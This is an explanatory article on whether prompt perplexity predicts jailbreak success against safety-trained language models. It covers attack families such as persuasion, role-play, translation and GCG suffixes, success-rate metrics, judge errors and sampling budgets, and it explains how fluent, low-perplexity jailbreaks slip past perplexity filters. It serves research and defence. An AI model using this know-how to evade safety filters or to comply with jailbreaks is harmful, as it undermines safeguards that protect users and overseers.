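# How perplexity relates to a language model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts

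## Perplexity, jailbreaks and the claims that link them

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower values mean better prediction. Researchers have long used it to compare language models. Since 2023, some have also used it to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some papers report that jailbreaks have unusually high perplexity, while others present low perplexity as a strength of a jailbreak. Another question is whether models that predict text better are easier to attack. Findings on these points need not conflict, because they concern different comparisons.

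### From tokens to perplexity

A language model works on short chunks of text called tokens. A common word is often a single token, and a rare word is often several. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, which is how the course slides in Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025) define a language model. The same probabilities can be used to score text the model didn't write. For each token in a prompt, one looks up the probability the model assigned to it based on the tokens before it.

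The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.69, and a token at 0.001 has a surprisal of about 6.91. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, as in the standard formula in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

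Here x is a text of n tokens, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it.

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of an invented text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.001. Their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 6.91, which average 2.82. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 16.8, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among roughly 17 equally likely tokens at each step. If the last token were replaced with one that the model gave a probability of 0.5, the average surprisal would drop to 1.27 and the perplexity to about 3.6. A single unlikely token accounts for the whole difference, though it would have moved the average much less in a longer text.

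In papers on jailbreaks, "perplexity" can refer to quite different measurements. The formula takes a text and a model, so it can be used to compare different texts under one model or different models on one text. The scoring model also need not be the model under attack. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored every prompt with GPT-2, a small, old model, although the jailbreaks they collected targeted other models.

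### Refusals, jailbreaks and success rates

Language models first learn to predict very large amounts of text, some of it harmful, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then add safety training, which is meant to make the model decline certain categories of request. They may train the model on harmful instructions paired with refusals, or ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model towards the preferred kind. Safety training uses less data, and less varied data, than pretraining, as *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) pointed out and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates.

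Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt for forbidden behaviour by submitting a modified version of it. Their mildest example of such a prompt is a question about which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. They sort the outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, where the model misunderstands the prompt or goes off topic. The unclear cases matter for perplexity. A very strange prompt can fail because the model refuses it or because the model cannot understand it, and only the refusal can be credited to safety training.

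The usual summary of such experiments is the attack success rate (ASR). Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, define it as the number of successful jailbreak prompts divided by the number tried. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use another common version: the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the allowed attempts succeeds. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose an attacker tries five wordings of each of ten requests, and exactly one wording per request works. The ASR is 20% over prompts and 100% over requests. Each wording has its own perplexity, so a rate over requests assigns a single outcome to prompts with different perplexities.

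Adversarial prompts come in many attack families, meaning groups of prompts made in the same way, but by their look most of them fall into four kinds:

- Plain request: the harmful request in ordinary words, with nothing added.
- Role-play or persuasion: readable prose that wraps the request in a story, a persona or an argument. Prompts of this kind are fluent jailbreaks when their perplexity lies in the range of normal text.
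- Translated or encoded text: the request in a language with little training data, such as Zulu, or in a scheme such as Base64, which turns text into what looks like a random run of letters and digits.
- Optimised suffix: a request followed by a string that an automated search has found, usually unreadable to people. The best-known search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG.

Nguyen and colleagues tested examples of all four on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded, as judged by another language model, Qwen3-30B.

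| Kind of prompt | Method tested | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Role-play | DeepInception, a nested science-fiction story | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| Persuasion | Persuasive paraphrases | 22% | 100% | 36% |
| Translated text | Four low-resource languages | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Optimised suffix | GCG | 18% | 34% | 28% |

These figures do not rank the methods fairly. The persuasion attack had five candidate responses per request and the translation attack four, while the suffix attack and the story had one each, and using a different judge changes the order of the rows. Nguyen and colleagues also did not set out to measure perplexity. Still, the plain and persuasive requests in the first and third rows are both ordinary English, and on Llama 2 the plain requests never succeeded while the persuasive ones succeeded for 22% of requests,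 so readable text alone is not enough to make an attack work.

### Three claims about perplexity

Arguments about perplexity and jailbreaks tend to run together three claims:

- Detection: adversarial prompts have higher perplexity than harmless prompts.
- Prompt susceptibility: among prompts with the same harmful aim, perplexity predicts which ones a given model will answer.
- Model susceptibility: models with lower perplexity on ordinary text are easier to attack than models with higher perplexity, or harder.

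Whether perplexity can detect adversarial prompts depends on the kind of attack. The evidence is strong for prompts with suffixes generated by GCG and absent for jailbreaks written by hand. Alon and Kamfonas used GCG to generate 1,407 suffix prompts and compared them with about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the suffix prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but the 79 handwritten jailbreaks in their collection had perplexities similar to those of regular text. Some harmless prompts, often very short ones or ones that contained code, mathematics or foreign words, had higher perplexity than the attacks.

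None of this shows whether high-perplexity prompts work better. Alon and Kamfonas sorted their prompts by intention, attack or ordinary use, and deliberately did not consider whether an attack had succeeded against any particular model. Perplexity could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without predicting which harmful prompts succeed. Some of the generated prompts still contained the search's starting string, a row of 20 exclamation marks, and had perplexities below 18. Alon and Kamfonas found that string harmless in their tests and set those prompts aside. Had they kept them and recorded successes, they might well have found that success rises with perplexity, but only because the search had never finished the attacks with the lowest perplexity.

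The reverse inference also fails, because perplexity can predict compliance without helping anyone detect attacks. Suppose a model answers one wording of a request, with a perplexity of 20, far more often than another wording with a perplexity of 40 (these numbers are again illustrative). Both values are common among harmless prompts, so nobody could use them to identify the attack.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) assembled 100 jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and found that the prompts' perplexities lay at or below the range of benign prompts. A perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that score above a threshold, flagged none of 3,000 test records, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks. These records come from running the same 100 prompts against six models at five thresholds, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 separate prompts would.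 Pratap and colleagues also define the type of jailbreak they study partly by its ordinary perplexity, which made it almost certain that the filter would flag nothing. The result shows that a prompt need not look odd to succeed, but it cannot show how common such jailbreaks are.

The same experiment shows why claims about prompts should be kept separate from claims about models. With no defence in place, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56. If a single model scores the prompts, each prompt has the same perplexity whichever model receives it, so the prompts' perplexities cannot explain why Granite failed on 56 and Google's Gemma 4 on none. The difference must come from the models, and it may or may not be related to how well they predict text. A model's susceptibility can also vary with the form of the attack.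 DeepSeek-r1 refused all 100 prompts, but when Pratap and colleagues spread the harmful goal over four turns of conversation, 75.7% of the attacks on it succeeded.

Lower perplexity can go with more successful attacks when comparing prompts, but with fewer when comparing models. In a hypothetical example, model A has a perplexity of 8 on a standard body of text and model B has a perplexity of 14. Model A answers 12% of fluent jailbreaks and 4% of strange-looking ones, while model B answers 60% and 40%. Prompts with lower perplexity succeed more often on both models, yet the model with lower perplexity is much harder to attack. Someone who concluded from the prompt comparison alone that low perplexity makes a model vulnerable would choose model B, which is easier to attack.

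Detection and model susceptibility are even less closely related. A detector can separate prompts with adversarial suffixes from harmless ones without using the target model, as Alon and Kamfonas did with GPT-2. One model could also be more vulnerable than another to jailbreaks whose perplexities exactly matched those of harmless prompts.

It is not obvious in advance whether a model should be more susceptible to adversarial prompts with high or low perplexity. Unusual text may fall outside what safety training covered, so that a model can follow the request but has never learned to refuse it in that form. Wei and colleagues explain the success of Base64 prompts this way. But a model may also understand familiar text better. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, found that prompts with lower perplexity usually, though not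 always, gave better results on ordinary tasks.

### How one claim turns into another

Yi and colleagues show the confusion in their survey when they write that low-perplexity jailbreaks more often escape the classifiers that defenders use, "thus achieving higher success rates". The first half of the claim is about detection, but the second reads like a statement about what the model will answer, and "thus" implies that it follows from the first.

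The step is valid only for a system that has a filter in front of the model. There an attack has to clear two hurdles:

P(success) = P(prompt passes the filter) × P(model complies, given that the prompt passed)

Low perplexity helps a prompt pass the filter, but the survey's sentence gives no reason to think that it also makes the model more likely to answer. Suppose that fluent prompts always pass the filter and the model answers 20% of them, while strange prompts pass 10% of the time and the model answers 40% of those that reach it. Fluent prompts then succeed 20% of the time and strange ones 4%. Without the filter, strange prompts would succeed twice as often as fluent ones, assuming that those it had blocked fare like those it let through. An experiment could correctly report either ranking, but only the one without the filter describes the model's own behaviour.

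Yi and colleagues support their sentence by citing two papers that introduce attacks, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter. Elsewhere in the survey, they discuss a different method, also named AutoDAN, which searches for suffixes that are both readable and successful. They say such methods are stealthier and have higher success rates across different models. But they add that this one succeeded at most 35% of the time on Llama-2-chat, so its readable suffixes still usually failed against a model with strong safety training.

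*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that persuasion-based prompts had a perplexity of 23.62, well within the fluent range, but did not consistently beat rival attacks on attack success rate. The paper presents the low perplexity as an advantage in evading perplexity-based defences. Whether a prompt succeeds in jailbreaking the model has to be tested separately, because perplexity doesn't measure how the model responds.

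## Choosing how to compute a prompt's perplexity

A prompt's perplexity depends on which model scores it, which tokens enter the average, what text comes before them, and how the scoring model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) divides the prompt. Any of these choices can change how prompts rank by perplexity, so they can also change a correlation between perplexity and attack success.

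### The scoring model

The simplest option is to compute every prompt's perplexity with one general model, such as GPT-2, which Alon and Kamfonas used. This keeps scores comparable across target models and works even when a target's developer doesn't expose token probabilities. But the prompts with high perplexity under GPT-2 may be very different from those with high perplexity under the target, especially outside English. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) point out in *Broken-Token* that GPT-2's tokenizer needs six tokens for a three-character Chinese greeting.

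Another option is to compute a prompt's perplexity with the target model itself, which gives a self-perplexity. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, built perplexity filters this way for five chat models. They set each model's threshold at the highest perplexity it gave to any prompt in a fixed set of plain harmful requests. When they ran the same ordinary instructions through all five filters, Vicuna's blocked about 11% of them and Falcon's under 3%.

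Self-perplexity is the natural choice for testing whether a single model complies more often with text it predicts well. It doesn't work for comparing target models, because the scale changes with the model. A prompt could score 30 on one model and 45 on another just because the second model is worse at predicting text in general, had different chat training, or uses a different tokenizer, so the higher score doesn't show that the prompt is more unusual.

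A prompt's perplexity can depend heavily on which model scores it. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers. These are not jailbreaks, but measuring their perplexity involves the same choice of scorer. The successful prompts for each of seven open-weight targets were scored twice, once by the target and once by Llama-3.1-8B. One attack method produced strings of rare characters. For the target DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the median perplexity per character of these strings was 6.8 million when scored by the target and 24,000 when scored by Llama, even though the target is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its attack prompts had the highest median perplexity of the seven sets when each target scored its own, but only the fifth highest when Llama scored them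 all. A second method produced prompts closer to English, and their two scores were similar, at 4.9 and 4.7. The choice of scorer therefore matters most for a sample that mixes fluent and garbled attacks.

A count model computes perplexity without a neural network. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text. Their model estimates a token's probability from how often it followed the previous one, after adding one to every count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. Anyone can look up which pair made a score high, and the scorer isn't based on any of the target models. On ordinary instructions, its perplexities correlated well with those of Llama 2-7B. But because it uses only one previous token, it cannot detect when a grammatical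 sentence is unrelated to the paragraph before it.

This scorer's results also depend on its training text. Boreiko and colleagues' filter rejected only one of 300 harmful requests in English, but when they translated the requests, it rejected 69% of the Finnish versions, 29% of the German ones and none of the Chinese ones. If a study mixed translated and English jailbreaks, some of the variation in the perplexity this scorer assigns would come from language alone.

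### Which tokens to average

When a prompt contains an adversarial suffix, a researcher can compute perplexity over the whole prompt, the suffix alone, or the stretch with the highest perplexity anywhere in the prompt. The whole prompt is what the target model receives, but a long harmless passage can hide a strange one. Scoring only the added text avoids this problem if the researcher knows where that text starts. This is easy for a suffix but often impossible for a persuasive paraphrase, because the attacker has rewritten the request itself instead of adding text to it.

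Windowed perplexity needs no such boundary. Jain and colleagues split each prompt into ten-token windows, computed the perplexity of each and kept the highest. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) compared this with whole-prompt perplexity on 1,012 suffix attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, using six chat models to compute perplexity. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance. Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, and the highest window between 0.77 and 0.91.

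The first result followed from the choice of prompts, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues had picked harmless ones whose whole-prompt perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. The second shows that two sets of prompts can look the same when perplexity is computed over one span and clearly different when it is computed over another, even with the same scorer and the same text. A study that found no relation between whole-prompt perplexity and attack success would therefore not have ruled out a relation between success and the perplexity of the strangest passage.

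The best window length in that experiment was one token for two of the models, ten for three and fifteen for one, while twenty did worst on all six. Trying five lengths and reporting the one with the strongest correlation will overstate the relation, so the length should be fixed before looking at the outcomes. Longer prompts also contain more windows, which makes a high maximum perplexity more likely.

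### What comes before the prompt

A token's surprisal depends on the text before it, so a passage can be surprising alone but quite predictable in context. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, give the example of two consecutive sentences about the emperor Nero. GPT-2 gave the second sentence a perplexity of 187.9 when it was scored alone. The first sentence had a perplexity of 77.3 over 17 tokens, and the pair had 60.6 over 27 tokens. Because surprisals add up, these figures imply that the second sentence had a perplexity of only about 40 when it followed the first.

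For the same reason, a suffix should be scored after its request, with only the suffix's tokens in the average. Scoring the suffix alone would measure a text that the target never sees.

A chat model receives the user's words wrapped in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing who is speaking, and often preceded by a system prompt with the developer's instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues scored the user's tokens after each model's own template and system prompt. Al-Lawati and colleagues scored raw text with no template. Including the template better matches the input the target model processes, while omitting it makes scorers with different templates easier to compare. Neither choice is wrong, but an analysis shouldn't mix values computed in the two ways.

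If the template is included, its tokens should serve as context but not count toward the average. Suppose a template has 80 tokens with a perplexity of 2, and two prompts, one of 20 tokens and one of 200, each have a perplexity of 50. Averaging over all the tokens gives the short prompt a perplexity of 3.8 and the long one 19.9, a difference that comes entirely from including the template.

A smaller decision is whether to count the first token, which many scorers cannot assign a probability because nothing comes before it. Al-Lawati and colleagues put a special start token before the prompt wherever the tokenizer had one, so that the first real token counted too. Leaving out the first token of a ten-token prompt would drop a tenth of the text.

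### Tokens, bytes and characters

Perplexity is an average per token, and different tokenizers split the same text differently. Even a single tokenizer can split two texts of the same length into very different numbers of tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan used GPT-4o's tokenizer on a 613-character passage and got 128 tokens. When they enciphered the passage by shifting each letter three places in the alphabet, its length stayed the same but the token count rose to 294. If both versions had the same perplexity, the enciphered one would contain 2.3 times as much surprisal in total.

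The usual remedy is to divide the total surprisal by the number of bytes instead. A byte is the unit in which computers store text: an English letter takes one and a Chinese character usually three. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, give a conversion that amounts to this:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}} \times \log_2(\text{PPL})$$

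Suppose that two models score the same text of 100 bytes:

| | Tokens | Perplexity | Bits per token | Total bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 20 | 4.32 | 86.4 | 0.86 |
| Model B | 25 | 12 | 3.58 | 89.6 | 0.90 |

Model A assigns the text about nine times as much probability as model B does, a difference of 3.2 bits. Model B still has the lower perplexity, but only because its slightly larger total in bits is averaged over more tokens.

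Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They considered untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary splits the text into fewer tokens but makes each one less likely, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens got the best score. Researchers often describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) does, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare models that divide text in different ways.

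The conversion is still enough for the example, which compares how much probability two models give to the same text. It doesn't show that the model with the lower figure is better.

Measuring per byte instead of per token matters even with a single scorer, because prompts differ in how many tokens they need per byte. Al-Lawati and colleagues used perplexity per character because a tokenizer may split a rare character into several byte tokens, and the later ones are easy to predict, which lowers the perplexity per token. For plain English text, where each character is one byte, perplexity per character is 2 raised to the bits per byte, so it is much lower than ordinary perplexity. The real user prompts in their study had a median of 1.9, which corresponds to about 0.93 bits per byte.

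They went back to perplexity per token when comparing prompts that came from the same method, had the same number of tokens and were evaluated with the same scorer. Perplexity per token then ranks prompts by their total probability, whereas dividing by characters would have made the ranking also depend on token length.

### Low perplexity and meaningful text

Low perplexity means that the scoring model could predict a prompt, not that the prompt makes sense. Repetition shows this most clearly. Wang and colleagues took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles, with an average perplexity of 412 under GPT-2. When they repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times, the average dropped to 4.8. Perplexity fell even though the repetition made the text worse, because a model that has seen a phrase several times assigns a high probability to seeing it again. The row of exclamation marks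 that Alon and Kamfonas found in some unfinished attacks had a low perplexity for the same reason.

Adding nonsense to a sentence can lower its perplexity even when the nonsense doesn't repeat any part of the sentence. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives the example of a short Chinese sentence whose perplexity fell from 17.21 to 5.85 when a long string of nonsense words was put in front of it.

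The paper attributes the drop to the added length, since *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* also found lower average perplexities in datasets with longer texts.

Small edits can raise perplexity. Removing only the final punctuation mark from the Wikipedia passages, which hardly affects a human reader, raised Wang and colleagues' average from 169 to 280. This test included some very short passages that the repetition test left out. If one group of jailbreaks ends in full stops and another doesn't, that alone may explain part of the difference in their perplexities.

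### Why to analyse logarithms

Perplexity is an exponential, so a few strange texts can dominate an average. The Wikipedia passages had a mean perplexity of 412 and a standard deviation of 3,546, more than eight times the mean. Suppose nine prompts have a perplexity of 30 and one has 10,000. Their mean is 1,027, which is not close to any of them. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 54.

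If one prompt has a far higher perplexity than the rest, whether it succeeded could decide the sign of an ordinary correlation between raw perplexity and attack success. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 20 to 40 counts as much as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. The logarithm of perplexity is the average surprisal. Bits per byte is already logarithmic, so it needs no conversion. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the prompts, so rank correlations stay the same, and a filter flags the same prompts if its threshold is converted too.

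### Surprisal minus entropy

Surprisal doesn't distinguish between a token that is unlikely because many continuations were possible and one that is unlikely because the model expected something else. One proposed measure for adversarial prompts separates the two by subtracting the entropy, which is the surprisal the model expects on average before it sees the next token:

$$d_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

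The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01, and therefore a surprisal of 4.61. If the model assigns the same probability to each of 100 tokens, the entropy is also 4.61, and the difference between surprisal and entropy is zero. If it assigns 0.99 to one other token, the entropy is about 0.06 and the difference is about 4.55. Only in the second case is the token more surprising than average for its context. For text sampled from the model's own probabilities, the difference averages zero.

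The idea has been used for longer in other tasks. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) uses a standardised version to detect machine-written text, and reports that subtracting the expected value gives a more stable statistic. The "Entropy Gap Score" in *When Less is More* (2026) is average surprisal minus entropy, without the standardisation. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) derives the same difference, with the sign reversed, for the case where the expectation is computed with one model and the score with another. *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens* (2024) looks for low-probability tokens where entropy is low, to tell whether a text was in a model's training data.

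There is little evidence on subtracting entropy from surprisal for adversarial prompts beyond an informal exploration with GPT-2, which didn't examine whether the attacks succeeded. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that entropy often rises inside adversarial suffixes, so subtracting it could remove part of the signal. When they ran the same detector on each quantity separately, with Llama 2-7B as the scorer, surprisal reached an AUROC of 0.92 and entropy 0.88. They didn't test the difference between the two. Until someone does, an analysis should include it alongside plain surprisal, not as a replacement.

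### A reasonable default

A study of whether perplexity predicts compliance could sensibly start by scoring every prompt with one open model that has had no chat training, and reporting the model's exact version. One example is Llama-3.1-8B, the common scorer in Al-Lawati and colleagues' experiment. The scorer should read the raw prompt after a start token, with no chat template, and the main measure should be bits per byte over the whole prompt. For suffix attacks, it also helps to report the suffix's own value in context and the highest value in any ten-token window. Publishing the token and byte counts lets others convert the results.

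Researchers should then repeat the analysis with a second scorer that comes from a different model family and uses a different tokenizer. If the relation between perplexity and attack success has the same direction and roughly the same size, it probably doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities. If it appears with only one scorer, the prompts may differ in language, formatting or token length in a way that raises perplexity only under that scorer. Where the target's probabilities are available, self-perplexity can be a third measure, but only for comparing prompts on that target.

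## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

To correlate perplexity with attack success, a researcher needs a judge to label each response a success or a failure. Whether a prompt counts as successful depends on the judge, how many tries the attacker had, and how the experimenter set up the target model. If any of these differs between fluent and strange prompts, success can seem to rise or fall with perplexity even when the target is equally vulnerable to both.

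### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods in all on their three small models, including the four compared earlier, and scored the responses with three judges. Their 50 requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier, trained on pairs of answers that people had ranked, gives each response a risk score and counts anything above 0.5. The third judge, the source of the earlier figures, is Qwen3-30B, a general model following the written criteria of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that assesses how useful an answer to a forbidden request is. It decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The published StrongREJECT method combines these into one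 score:

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the specificity rating, and c is the convincingness rating. A response rated 3 on both scores exactly 0.5, just short of the threshold, so a vague answer doesn't count as a success.

The table gives the share of requests that succeeded, averaged over the three target models.

| Method | What the target model received | Responses per request | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
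|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | The request in Zulu or one of three other languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | Prompts that another model kept revising | Up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | Paraphrases by the target model itself | Up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | A nested science-fiction story | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | The request with an optimised suffix | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
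| AutoDAN | A prompt found by genetic search | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | Persuasive paraphrases | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | Twenty harmful questions with answers, then the request | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| None | The plain request | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translated prompts rank first under keyword matching and last under the model judge. When Nguyen and colleagues read one Vicuna response for each of the 50 requests, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't help with the request. The 96.0% success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether safety training works in those languages.

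The most useful comparison for perplexity is between persuasion prompts, which are readable, and GCG prompts, which usually aren't. Keyword matching gives them almost the same success rate. The classifier gives GCG about three times the success rate of persuasion, while the model judge gives persuasion about twice the rate of GCG. A researcher who treated them as low- and high-perplexity prompts would find that success rises with perplexity under the classifier and falls under the model judge.

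Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to show which judge was right, and they didn't repeat the full experiment to see how much the rates vary. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive paraphrases and then judged the responses to them, which may have favored that attack. Neither judge was consistently stricter than the other. For DeepInception, the classifier counted no response from any model as a successful attack, while Qwen3-30B counted 37.3%.

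### Judge errors that vary with perplexity

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation between the true success rate, α, and the rate a judge reports on average:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

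Suppose that 10% of fluent prompts and 10% of garbled prompts really succeed, and that the judge recognises every real success. It wrongly passes 2% of the failures from fluent prompts and 30% of those from garbled ones (all these figures are invented). The observed rates are then:

- Fluent prompts: 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.8%
- Garbled prompts: 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 37%

Garbled prompts seem to work three times as often, and the judge's errors account for the whole difference.

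A judge with good overall accuracy can still make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first system and misses more successful attacks on the second.

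Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that unreadable suffixes may confuse a model into producing responses that judges mistake for successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides some evidence on judge errors, with human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five attacks. A StrongREJECT judge had flagged all of these responses as successes, but people rated only 1,437, or 22%, as harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. They would probably do better on a full set of responses, since the labeled set left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge.

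The judges did not always make more errors on stranger prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, one judge was best at separating harmful from harmless responses when the attack was GCG, with an AUROC of 0.64. Another correctly classified only 45% of the same model's responses to plain requests. Researchers therefore can't assume which way judge error will bias a correlation and have to measure it on their own data.

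Judges can also skew results by missing successful attacks. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that small changes, such as to the style of a response, could add up to 0.24 to the share of harmful responses that a judge missed. Story prompts tend to produce stories, so a judge that handles fiction badly would understate the success of some fluent jailbreaks. That may be why the classifier gave DeepInception a score of zero.

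The wording of a judge's instructions also affects how many responses are counted as harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions that shared one definition of harm and had the same judge model apply them all. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was most accurate. Rates for copyright requests moved by up to 39.6 points, while rates for harassment requests didn't change. A shift that affected all prompts equally would do little to a correlation with perplexity, but an uneven shift like this one will affect it if the copyright requests in a sample have unusual perplexities.

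### The number of attempts

When one success in several attempts is enough, the number of attempts matters. If they are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01). The chance of at least one success is then about 60% with 90 attempts and about 98% with 400. Attack families that get more attempts therefore look stronger, even if each attempt is no more effective. Because prompts in one family tend to have similar perplexities, a difference in the number of attempts can look like an effect of perplexity.

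Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear example of an unequal comparison in an earlier study of Llama 2-13B. The study reported 89% success for an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings, and 31% for GCG. But the sampling attack generated 392 responses per request, while GCG generated only one. Anyone who measured the perplexity of the prompts would find that ordinary text succeeded almost three times as often as text with GCG's strange suffixes, but couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the 391 extra tries.

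The model judge's figures for persuasion and GCG have the same problem on a smaller scale. Persuasion succeeded on 52.7% of requests, with five responses to each. The share of individual responses that succeeded could therefore be anywhere from 10.5%, if only one of the five worked on each successful request, to 52.7%, if all five did. GCG's rate of 26.7%, with one response per request, falls within that range, so the published rates don't show which kind of prompt is more likely to work on a single try.

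Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of budgets. On Vicuna, rewriting had succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. When they allowed each method at most five responses per request, rewriting dropped to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the response limit alone may not explain the reversal.

Repeated sampling also raises the measured success rate of plain requests. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests once, unchanged, none succeeded under any of the three judges. When they sent each request 100 times, all of them succeeded at least once under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier, 50% under the model judge and about 42% in an informal manual check. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

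Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success for about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if every attempt failed. Best-of-N, an attack that repeatedly resubmits a request with random changes to its letters, makes many attempts with text that is likely to have high perplexity. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after correcting for the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful.

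Choosing the best of many settings is another way of getting extra attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then sends the request in it. On Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 81% of requests, but the average was 15.94%. The best version left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request wasn't enciphered. The 30 versions that did change letters averaged 6%. Reporting 81% as the success rate of a cipher attack would be misleading, because that result came from readable text.

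### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, it always chooses the most likely one. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings, using Llama 2 chat models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests but raised it from almost no chance to a small chance for others, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

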